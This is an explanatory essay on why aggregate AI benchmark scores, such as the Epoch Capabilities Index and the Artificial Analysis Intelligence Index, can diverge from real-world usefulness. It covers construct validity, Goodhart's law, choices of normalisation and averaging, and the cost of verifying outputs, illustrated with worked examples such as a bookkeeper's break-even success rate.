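# Why aggregate benchmark scores can diverge from real-world usefulness

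## What does an aggregate benchmark score measure, and what is usefulness?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to different AI systems and compare the results, and developers publish such results when they release a new model. No single benchmark covers everything people want from an AI system, so many comparisons rely on an aggregate score, which combines results from many tasks or benchmarks into one number. That number can be a reasonable guess at how useful a system is, but the score and usefulness are different quantities, and one can rise without an equal rise in the other.

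### From one question to an index

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the parts of a benchmark with GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems. The phenomenon, which is what the designers want to know about, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems. The metric, which is the rule for marking answers, is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the stored one.

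An invented question of this type might read, "A baker packs 12 rolls into each of 7 boxes and sells 5 of the boxes. How many rolls remain?" The stored answer is 24. A program sends the question to the model, picks out the final number in the reply and compares it with 24. This program is part of the harness, the software around a model during a test, which also includes any tools, the handling of memory, and limits on time or spending. A different harness can change the same model's mark. GSM8K's designers, for example, gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would prefer that the benchmark itself deal with arithmetic, because otherwise differences in testers' setups alone can change scores. The program may also reject "two dozen", and it accepts 24 even if the model reached it by faulty reasoning.

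Suppose the test has 1,000 such questions and the model gets 900 right. Its nominal score, the result as printed, is 90%. Now suppose the same model scores 70% on a second benchmark, where each question offers four options. Someone who guesses blindly on that test gets about 25%, so the two results do not start from the same floor. A common remedy is to rescale each result so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect result becomes 100:

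normalised score = 100 × (nominal score − chance) / (100 − chance)

For the second benchmark this gives 100 × (70 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 60. For the word problems, where a blind guess almost never succeeds, the score stays at 90. The aggregate score is the plain average of these two normalised scores, which is 75. The average of the nominal scores would have been 80. The question about the rolls accounts for 0.05 points of the aggregate score.

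Other indices rescale differently. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) compares methods on eight benchmarks that report results in different units, and only some of them treat higher results as better. Where a benchmark has a fixed reference value, the normalised score is the result divided by that value, so a score of 1 matches the reference. The summary row averages the eight scores.

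The score of 75 is therefore an average, under a rule somebody chose, of how often one system in one harness gave answers that the metrics accepted on particular samples of questions. It is a real measurement, but no step from the question about the baker's rolls to the final index involved a person who needed something done.

### Usefulness as a difference

Utility, in the sense used here, is what a particular user gains by using a system for a particular purpose, compared with doing without it, after all costs:

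utility = result with the system − result without it − costs

A user has to pay for the system, wait for its answers, give it instructions, and spend time or money checking the output (the verification cost). If the system fails too often, these burdens outweigh the benefit of its good answers. The break-even success rate is the success rate at which the two are equal.

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper needs 60 minutes to match a batch of invoices to payments by hand. With a language model, the bookkeeper spends 10 minutes giving instructions and 30 minutes checking, and the finished batch is the same. The model saves 20 minutes, though the subscription costs money. A more experienced colleague can do the batch by hand in 35 minutes, so if instructing and checking the model still takes 40 minutes, the colleague loses 5 minutes by using it. The model's benchmark scores are the same in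 both cases, but its utility depends on who uses it and for what, so a leaderboard can't list it as a property of the model alone.

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) is an early statement of this idea in language research. It applies the economist's notion of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good, to both the practitioners who use language models and the leaderboards that rank those models. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that a leaderboard is not a consumer, but treating it as one lets them write down what a ranking rewards and compare it with what practitioners want.

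A model's leaderboard rank can differ from its usefulness to practitioners in several ways. Extra accuracy improves a model's rank only if it overtakes another model, whereas a practitioner can benefit from any improvement. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which a very simple model reaches 78% accuracy, a somewhat larger one 81% and the leader 92%. Many people might want a light, cheap model with about 85% accuracy, but it would not top the leaderboard. Rankings also ignore the cost of running a model. For some time GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, held the best results on several tasks, even though it was too big for most researchers to reproduce and access to it was restricted. A typical leaderboard also gives no credit for robustness, such as performing well on unfamiliar text or equally well for different groups of people.

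This opinion paper includes no survey of what practitioners value, but its argument needs little such evidence. It assumes only that more accuracy or lower cost never makes a user worse off if everything else stays the same. Under that assumption, accuracy scores are enough to choose between two models that differ only in accuracy, since everyone should take the more accurate one. In practice, models differ in many ways at once, and users weigh the differences differently. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that no single ranking can satisfy everyone, and they want leaderboards to publish figures such as model size, energy efficiency and delay so that users can re-rank the models.

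Their definition does not explicitly subtract what the user could have done alone. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) makes that subtraction by defining utility as a change in a person's capability in a given setting.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

Anyone who chooses a system by its score uses the score as a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. People often confuse two different complaints about proxies.

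One possibility is that the score was a poor guide to usefulness from the start. A test of grade-school mathematics may have little to do with how well a model matches invoices. This is a limit of measurement, and it would exist even if developers had never heard of the test or tried to game it.

The other complaint is that a score that used to be a fair guide has become a worse one because people tried to raise it. This is Goodhart's law in the strict sense, in which a statistical link between a proxy and a goal tends to weaken once people act to raise the proxy. The law assumes that there was a link to begin with. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) similarly separates the task of choosing a metric closer to the true goal from that of preventing gaming. The two problems also need different remedies, since keeping test questions secret does not help a benchmark that covers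 the wrong work, and a more realistic benchmark can still lose its value once its questions have leaked.

### Construct validity

The first complaint concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. "Reasoning" in a language model can't be observed directly either.

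Evidence for construct validity comes in several forms. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the phenomenon, and predictive validity if its results forecast later performance. It has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they do not agree with those of tests of something else. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the last two to fifty-six AI benchmarks.

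Bean and colleagues examined how much of this evidence benchmark designers supply. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for the language conferences). A keyword search for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened these for relevance, which left 522; the team had checked its screening against human labels on 50 articles. Next, 29 expert reviewers examined the 522 by hand and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark. Each article had one reviewer, who answered a common list of questions about its phenomenon, tasks, metrics and claims.

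Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, such as definitions of "harmlessness". So only about 41% of the articles offered a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-language question. Most (81.3%) used exact match for at least part of their scoring, and 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark was a valid measure.

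Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark's questions are a sample from a larger set of possible questions, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a model scores 90% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, so its underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 88% and 92%. A reader who sees only the scores therefore can't tell whether another model that scores 91% is better.

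When two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. And it counts what authors reported, so a paper with no definition or error bars may still contain a sound test. Still, the review establishes that a reader usually cannot take a benchmark's validity on trust from the paper that introduced it.

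Even excellent construct validity would not make a benchmark score a measure of usefulness. A test could measure mathematical reasoning perfectly and still not measure how long a bookkeeper spends checking the model's answers, or how well she would have done the work without the model.

### Goodhart's law and its wordings

The second complaint goes back to central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began setting money-supply targets to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had, until then, shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls the episode in a short account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

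In a paper at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart proposed that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as containing the first reference to Goodhart's law. Goodhart later called his proposal a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) quotes Goodhart's reasoning that past statistical relationships depended on the policy the authorities were pursuing at the time, and so might not survive a change of policy. Steele illustrates this with wedding rings. Ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June, and perhaps with births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would be disappointed, because couples can marry without rings and have children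 without marrying.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell had separately formulated a similar law. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the law, which holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more subject it becomes to "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is to distort the processes it should monitor. The distortion of those processes goes beyond Goodhart's law. In Campbell's example, once teaching aims at test scores, the scores become a worse measure of what pupils know, and the teaching itself suffers.

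The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, stated the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took this up in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on audit in British universities, and wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers on AI often credit this wording to Goodhart himself; for example, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives it as the law's original statement in economic policy.

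The slip matters because Strathern's sentence claims more than Goodhart's. Goodhart said that a statistical regularity between two quantities *tends* to collapse under a certain kind of pressure. Strathern's version covers any measure and omits "tends". Taken literally, it would mean that a benchmark becomes worthless as soon as a developer tries to do well on it, which does not follow from anything Goodhart observed. How far the link between score and capability weakens depends on what people do to raise the score, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this can happen. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) stays closer to Goodhart, saying that an AI benchmark is valid only as long as performance on it correlates with the underlying capability, and that this correlation weakens when the benchmark becomes the target of optimisation.

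Both complaints apply to GSM8K. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they think its designers should have explained more fully how it relates to "logical reasoning" in general. That problem was present when the benchmark was released. They also report that models do significantly worse on a new set of similar questions. They take this as a likely sign of contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, and think contamination has probably helped raise scores over time. Contamination can happen without bad faith. When a benchmark is popular, researchers keep the techniques that raise its score, and over the years those techniques come to suit that particular test.

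## How do normalising and averaging shape the score?

An aggregate score depends on the arithmetic that combines its parts, even when no test questions have leaked and nobody has tried to raise the score. Two people can combine identical test results by different but reasonable rules and disagree about which system is better.

### The plain mean and the correction for chance

The simplest rule adds up a system's scores on *n* tests and divides by *n*:

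plain mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose system A scores 70 on a four-option multiple-choice test and 40 on a test with open answers, while system B scores 58 and 54. Their means are 55 and 56, so B leads. Correcting for chance, so that blind guessing counts as 0, lowers the multiple-choice scores to 60 for A and 44 for B and leaves the open-answer scores unchanged. The new means are 50 and 49, so A leads.

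The correction gives the multiple-choice test more weight, but it doesn't change either system's answers or usefulness to its users. It stretches the 75 points between chance and a perfect result to 100, so every raw point on that test counts for a third more. A's lead of 12 points there grows to 16, which outweighs B's lead of 14 on the other test. Leaving the scores alone and giving the multiple-choice test a weight of 4/7 instead of 1/2 would produce the same ranking, so normalising is a way of choosing weights, though it rarely looks like one.

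The correction makes sense if a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions then has an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on a four-option test, and solving for *k* gives the correction formula. On that assumption, A knows 60% of the answers and B knows 44%. But models do not always guess blindly. A model that can rule out two options on every question and picks at random between the other two scores 50% on average, and the formula credits it with knowing a third of the answers.

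### Dividing by a baseline

Another common recipe expresses each result as a percentage of what people achieve:

normalised score = 100 × system's score / human score

Although 100 now stands for human performance, the result depends on which humans took the test. If experts score 80 on both of the tests above, A's average is 68.8 and B's is 70, so B leads. If the human scores come instead from members of the public, who score 60 on the multiple-choice test and 80 on the other, A's average rises to 83.3 and B's to 82.1. A now leads, even though neither A's answers nor B's have changed.

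When results are normalised to a baseline and then averaged, the choice of baseline can change the ranking. Computer engineers met this problem in the 1980s when comparing how fast machines ran a set of programs. In one example from that debate, processor X takes 20 units of time on one program and 40 on another, while processor Y takes 10 and 80. If X is the baseline, Y's relative times are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so Y looks 25% slower. If Y is the baseline, X's relative times are 2 and 0.5, so X looks 25% slower. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for normalised results. For two numbers, this is the square root of their product. Here it gives 1 whichever processor is the baseline, so the two rate as equally fast. The geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so changing the baseline doesn't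 change how the processors compare.

A's geometric mean is 52.9 and B's is 56.0, so B leads whichever human baseline the scores are divided by. Subtracting from the scores, however, can change the ranking. The correction for chance subtracts as well as divides, and after it A leads again, with a geometric mean of 49.0 to B's 48.7.

Two years later, Smith (1988) replied in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, calling the geometric mean consistent but "consistently wrong". Smith reused the example above with its original weights, which give the first program 60% of the workload and the second 40%. The weighted average time is 28 for X and 38 for Y, so Y is slower. The weighted geometric means are 26.4 for X and 23.0 for Y, which make Y look faster, so a buyer who relied on them would choose the slower computer.

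In Smith's example, Computer 1 runs one program at 100 million operations per second and another at 0.1 million, while Computer 3 runs both at 5 million. The arithmetic mean of the speeds is 50.1 for Computer 1 and 5.0 for Computer 3, so Computer 1 looks ten times faster. But it needs 1,001 seconds to finish both programs, and Computer 3 needs 40. Smith recommends choosing an average that agrees with total time, the quantity that matters. For speeds, this is the harmonic mean, which amounts to total operations divided by total time. Any division by a baseline should come after aggregation.

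That solution works because seconds spent on different programs can be added together. AI benchmarks have no such common unit. A percentage point on a law test measures something different from a percentage point on a programming test, so there is no total that could show which average is right.

### Counting wins

Some benchmarks avoid mismatched scales by discarding the scores and keeping only the order. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call these benchmarks ordinal, and those that average scores cardinal. The usual ordinal recipe is the mean win rate:

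mean win rate = pairings in which the system ranks higher / all its pairings

A pairing here is one opponent on one test. When only A and B are compared, each wins one test, so they tie at 50%. If a system C joins them with 65 on the multiple-choice test and 30 on the open-answer test, A wins three of its four pairings and B wins two. If C instead scores 50 on both tests, B wins three and A wins two. C comes last in both cases, but whether A or B leads depends on C's scores.

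Real leaderboards have the same weakness. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied results from HELM, a benchmark suite that records several metrics for each model. They used its results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. For high-school world history, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, response time and answer length, which gives the same order as the mean win rate. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude-3-Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind two models it had beaten before. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

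### What voting theory rules out

A benchmark that ranks models from several tests resembles an election, with the models as candidates and the tests as voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system of a certain kind can meet a short list of reasonable demands. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, no ordinal rule can satisfy all of these at once:

- No single test dictates the final ranking.
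- If every test ranks one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- The final order of two models depends only on how the tests order those two, so adding a third model cannot flip it.
- The rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of test results, with three or more models.

The mean win rate meets the first two demands but fails the third, which is why C could determine whether A or B ranked higher. Arrow's theorem shows that any method of combining ranks that meets the third demand must fail at least one of the others.

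The theorem does not apply to cardinal benchmarks, because an average of scores uses the size of each gap as well as the order. But averaging assumes that gaps on different tests are comparable, and that assumption failed for A and B. The theorem also does not imply that every actual ranking is incoherent. It concerns rules that must handle every possible combination of results, and Gordienko and colleagues argue that this is an unreasonable demand for benchmarks, whose metrics behave in systematic ways.

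Gordienko and colleagues look for patterns under which this problem disappears. One is single-peakedness, which means the models can be arranged in a single order so that each metric has a top-ranked model and ranks the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Simple majority comparisons between models then produce a consistent ranking. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried from HELM's MMLU results, 1,426 (about 41%) had this pattern for all 57 subjects.

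Where no such pattern holds, ranking models by which one wins on most metrics can produce a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. A search over sets of three metrics found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Zhang and Hardt measured a related problem in cardinal benchmarks. They simulated replacing some of a test's correct answers with random ones, which pulls every model's score towards chance. This is the reverse of correcting for chance, and it shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order on that test. They then searched for the combination of such changes that would disturb the overall ranking most. On OpenLLM, which averages six rather different tests, the worst combination moved one model by 86% of the length of the table. On SuperGLUE, whose tests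 are more alike, the largest move was 33%.

These are worst cases, because the search could randomise nearly all of a test's answers, almost deleting the test. But when at least half of each test's answers had to stay intact, the largest move on OpenLLM was still 45%. Across the cardinal benchmarks, the more the tests disagreed about the models, the more such changes could disturb the ranking, with a correlation of 0.96 on the main measure. This is an observed pattern, not a theorem. An aggregate needs varied tests to represent the variety of real work, but that variety also makes its ranking depend more on how the tests are scaled and weighted.

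### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a researcher can infer them from the pattern of results. Educational testers do this to compare students who sat different exams, by estimating each student's ability and each exam's difficulty together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the same technique to AI models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

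expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, its ECI value. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is its slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities at once from the scores alone, without release dates or computing power, and reports a 90% credible interval for each model.

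The current index covers 264 models and uses 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14. It rescales scores so that chance performance counts as zero, and where it knows that some of a benchmark's questions are faulty, it also lowers the maximum score. The first version of FrontierMath's hardest tier had errors in 40% of its problems, so the best possible score was about 60%, and a raw score of 30% would become 50%. Epoch keeps each model's highest result on a benchmark when it has results at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking time. A customer who uses a cheaper setting may therefore get worse performance than the index suggests.

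A benchmark has more influence on a model's value if its results are less noisy and if it separates models at around that level of capability, so no benchmark has a fixed weight. This is statistically sensible, but it means that influence depends on how well a benchmark distinguishes models, not how much anyone needs its tasks.

Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to get convenient numbers, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the estimated gap between those two models. Its effect on a test score depends on the benchmark. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A rise in ECI from 140 to 150 lifts the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the curve, one ECI point adds about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. For a model that scores close to 0% or 100%, it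 adds almost nothing on either benchmark.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes absolute ECI values as "meaningless by themselves", although differences between models can be compared. It also warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. At the ECI's launch, for instance, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Unlike the time horizon, the ECI has no outside unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes this as a trade-off that lets the ECI combine many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret.

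### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, calculates its index as a weighted average and chooses the weights itself. Version 5.0.1, described in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, combines nine evaluations in four categories. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for 25%. Because the weights are public, readers can calculate how much a model must improve on any one evaluation to gain a point on the index.

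| Evaluation | Category | Weight | Improvement worth one index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 15% | 133 Elo points |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 5% | 20 percentage points |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 5% | 20 percentage points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 15% | 6.7 percentage points |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 15% | 6.7 percentage points |
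| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Science | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| AA-Omniscience: accuracy | General | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| AA-Omniscience: avoiding false answers | General | 5% | 20 percentage points |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 10% | 10 percentage points |

The percentages in the last column measure different kinds of success. On GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. On AutomationBench-AA, where models carry out tasks in simulated office software, a model gets partial credit for the objectives it completes but zero if it breaks a rule.

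AA-Briefcase, in which models prepare files for simulated business projects, produces an Elo rating rather than a percentage. Elo is a type of score from chess that reflects how often one competitor beats another. To include the rating in the average, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect of each Elo point within that range. The company says it may update such parameters as models improve.

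The category weights are judgements too. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave coding and scientific reasoning 20% each, and agents and general tasks 30% each. Sebastian Raschka, who publishes model profiles based on the index, lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 overall, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. If knowledge work and general knowledge counted for 30% each and the other two for 20% each, the total would be about 28. A firm that needs only knowledge work might care most about that score, and a laboratory about the science score.

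Artificial Analysis cautions that its index may not apply directly to every use. It also publishes separate indexes for fields such as law and finance. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, these weight each capability by how often it appears in real tasks in that field, which gives the weights a basis outside the tests. But frequency doesn't measure value, since a client's case can depend on a rare task.

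A point on the Epoch index is a fraction of the distance between two models, and a point on the Artificial Analysis index is a blend of percentages and ratings. Neither measures time saved or money earned. Any correlation between index points and an outside quantity such as revenue would have to be found empirically, because the definition of a point doesn't imply one.

### How much one factor explains

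Aggregates keep some value despite all these choices because benchmarks largely agree with one another. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. (Its page gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17.) Benchmarks agreed both within a category, such as mathematics, and across categories. The medians for these two groups were 0.68 and 0.79, though Epoch is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which.

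Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variation, and every benchmark listed for it had a positive weight. Psychologists typically find that the first component captures 40 to 60% of the variation in sets of human cognitive tests. The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Claude models were at one end of it, with strong results on tasks that involve operating software and weaker results on vision and advanced mathematics.

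The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues, which found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), with one by Ilic from the same year, which found a single factor. Even so, a large common factor makes an aggregate informative in ways that a single benchmark is not. Someone who knows a model's ECI value can estimate its score on a benchmark it has not been run on. Researchers can also compare models from different years that were never tested on the same benchmark, which is the purpose of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI. Its estimates of model capability rise roughly linearly over time, although the method doesn't use dates.

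The details of weighting also matter less when systems are further apart than A and B, which were nearly level and had opposite strengths. A system that scored 80 and 70 would beat both under every method described above. For a buyer who can't test twenty models, a large lead on a broad index is a sensible reason to try one model before another.

However, the ECI's median correlation of 0.90 with individual benchmarks may overstate the strength of the common factor, because those benchmarks are among its inputs. Fitting scores that helped build the index is weaker evidence than predicting scores on new tests. Long time spans also inflate the correlations, since newer models are better than much older ones at almost everything. Epoch notes that benchmarks covering a narrow window may disagree about some models, and a buyer usually chooses among models released within such a window.

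Agreement among tests also does not establish agreement with utility, because correlation does not carry over from one pair of quantities to the next. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.73, and the second correlates at 0.5 with how much a group of users gains from each model. The correlation between the first benchmark and those gains must lie within

0.73 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.73²)(1 − 0.5²))

which allows anything from −0.23 to 0.96. A negative value may be unlikely, but only data on users can exclude it, and the table of scores behind an index contains no such data. Benchmarks also have features in common that much everyday work lacks, such as a fully stated task and a fixed rule for marking it. Part of what they jointly measure could be skill at tasks of that kind.

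How far the common factor extends beyond benchmarks depends on why it exists, and Epoch describes two possible reasons. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a model that improves will improve at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes the pattern in the Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not bring exceptional results in advanced mathematics. It suggests testing the question with an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill, but it is hard to tell which skills are unusual without knowing what was in the models' training data. A higher index value is good evidence that a model will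 also be better at a task like matching invoices to payments if the deep account is right, whereas under the contingent account that depends largely on whether its developer has worked on similar tasks.

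## Why is usefulness not proportional to the score?

Even on a single kind of task, where there are no tests to weight and the score is just the share of attempts that succeed, usefulness can fail to be proportional to the score. A gain of ten percentage points may be worth nothing to a user, or it may turn a system that loses money into one that saves money, depending on the starting score.

### The break-even success rate

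Suppose an AI system succeeds at a task with probability *p*. A success gains the user *v*, a failure that nobody notices costs *c*, and delegating costs *k* whatever the outcome, because the user pays for the system and spends time on instructions. If doing the task by hand counts as 0, the average payoff from delegating it is

u(p) = pv − (1 − p)c − k

For the bookkeeper, a correctly matched batch of invoices might save $10 of work, an error that slips through might cost $30 to put right, and delegating might cost $2. The formula then becomes u(p) = 40p − 32. The payoff per batch is −$12 at a success rate of 50%, −$2 at 75%, $0 at 80% and $4 at 90%. Her break-even success rate is therefore 80%. The general formula is

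break-even success rate = (c + k) / (v + c)

If the system improves from 50% to 75%, the bookkeeper gains nothing, because working by hand would still be better for her at either rate. If it improves from 80% to 90%, she gains $4 per batch. The first improvement would add two and a half times as many points to a benchmark score as the second.

The formula is linear, with each percentage point adding 40 cents. The payoff curve bends because the bookkeeper can decline to use the system, which replaces every negative payoff with 0. An employee whose manager insists on the system can't decline, so the improvement from 50% to 75% matters to him because it cuts the loss from $12 to $2 per batch. His payoff still isn't proportional to the score, since doubling the success rate from 45% to 90% turns a loss of $14 into a gain of $4.

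The break-even rate depends heavily on what a mistake costs. If an unnoticed error costs the bookkeeper $6 instead of $30, the rate falls to 50%. If it costs $300, the rate rises to just over 97%. A system that succeeds 90% of the time would therefore be worth using in the first case but not in the second.

Researchers who study how people delegate work to AI use payoffs of the same form. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) subtracts separate amounts for the user's time and for the interruption of switching applications. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) adds the option of checking the output, which changes the curve considerably.

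### What checking changes

Suppose the bookkeeper can check each batch for another $3. The check catches 90% of failures, and when she finds one, she does that batch by hand. A caught failure then costs her only what she spent on delegating and checking. Her payoff from checked delegation is 10p − 0.1 × 30 × (1 − p) − 5, or 13p − 8.

| Success rate | Delegate, no check | Delegate and check | Best choice |
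|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$12.00 | −$1.50 | By hand ($0) |
| 75% | −$2.00 | $1.75 | Check |
| 80% | $0.00 | $2.40 | Check |
| 90% | $4.00 | $3.70 | No check |
| 95% | $6.00 | $4.35 | No check |

Checking lowers the break-even success rate from 80% to about 62%. It is worthwhile up to a rate of about 89%, after which the $3 check costs more than the errors it catches. Improving from 50% to 75% is now worth $1.75 per batch, while improving from 80% to 90% is worth only $1.60, because checking already provides part of the benefit at 80%. Cheap checking therefore makes usefulness more nearly proportional to the score. If a check cost $8, checked delegation would break even only at a success rate of 100%, and the bookkeeper's threshold would return to 80%.

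In the model of Huang and colleagues, workers also choose how hard to check. If the system succeeds with probability *pₐ* and the worker with probability *p_w*, a delegated task ends well with probability

pₐ + (1 − pₐ) × φ(s) × p_w

where φ(s) is the share of the system's errors that the worker finds with effort *s*. Each additional bit of effort finds fewer errors and costs more. The worker's payoff changes in a straight line with the share of tasks she delegates, so her best choice is almost always to delegate none of them or all of them, and a tiny change in her skill can flip that choice. With the paper's illustrative values, and a cost of 1 for doing a task by hand, the switch comes when the parameter for checking skill reaches about 0.35. Just below this point the worker does everything by hand. Just above it she delegates everything and checks with about three quarters of the maximum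 effort.

A better system can even leave an employer worse off, because the worker decides whether to delegate but the employer bears much of the loss. In the same illustration, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12. Suppose the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and can't detect any of the system's errors. When the system's success rate is 65%, she works by hand, which is worth 7.2 to the employer. At 68%, delegating becomes slightly better for her, and the employer's value drops to about 5.7. It returns to 7.2 only when the system succeeds about 74% of the time. These numbers are assumed rather than observed in a workplace, but the result doesn't require the worker to be careless or to misjudge anything.

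As AI systems produce more output, the need to check it may increasingly limit their value. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* describes an economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in which AI makes work cheap to produce, but people's capacity to check it stays scarce. They observe that companies have so far adopted AI mostly where people can check the output quickly, as with summaries, images and code. Using a second AI system as the checker is cheaper, but if both systems share the same assumptions, the checker will miss the errors that matter. For the bookkeeper, a cheap check helps little if it catches 30% of failures instead of 90%.

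A system that admits when it can't do a task also saves its user some checking. Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of batches and fails unnoticed on the other 30%. The bookkeeper would lose $4 per batch. If the system declined 25% of batches and failed unnoticed on only 5%, she would gain $3.50 per batch. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would score both systems at 70%.

### Chains of steps

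Many tasks succeed only if every step succeeds. If a task has *n* independent steps and each succeeds with probability *r*, the task succeeds with probability *rⁿ*. With 20 steps, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the overall rate from 36% to 82%, a gain of 46 points from four points per step. A 20-step task would reach the bookkeeper's break-even rate of 80% only if each step succeeded 98.9% of the time.

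Error recovery weakens this effect. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, might fail at 5% of its steps but notice and repair four out of five of those failures. Its effective success rate is then 99% per step, so it also completes 82% of tasks. If it repairs only half of its failures, it completes 60%. Recovery seems to matter in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, attributes the growth in the length of tasks models can handle mainly to their becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

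Steps are often not independent, either. An agent that gets 95% of steps right could complete as many as 95% of tasks if its errors all fall in the same few tasks. The 36% figure assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them.

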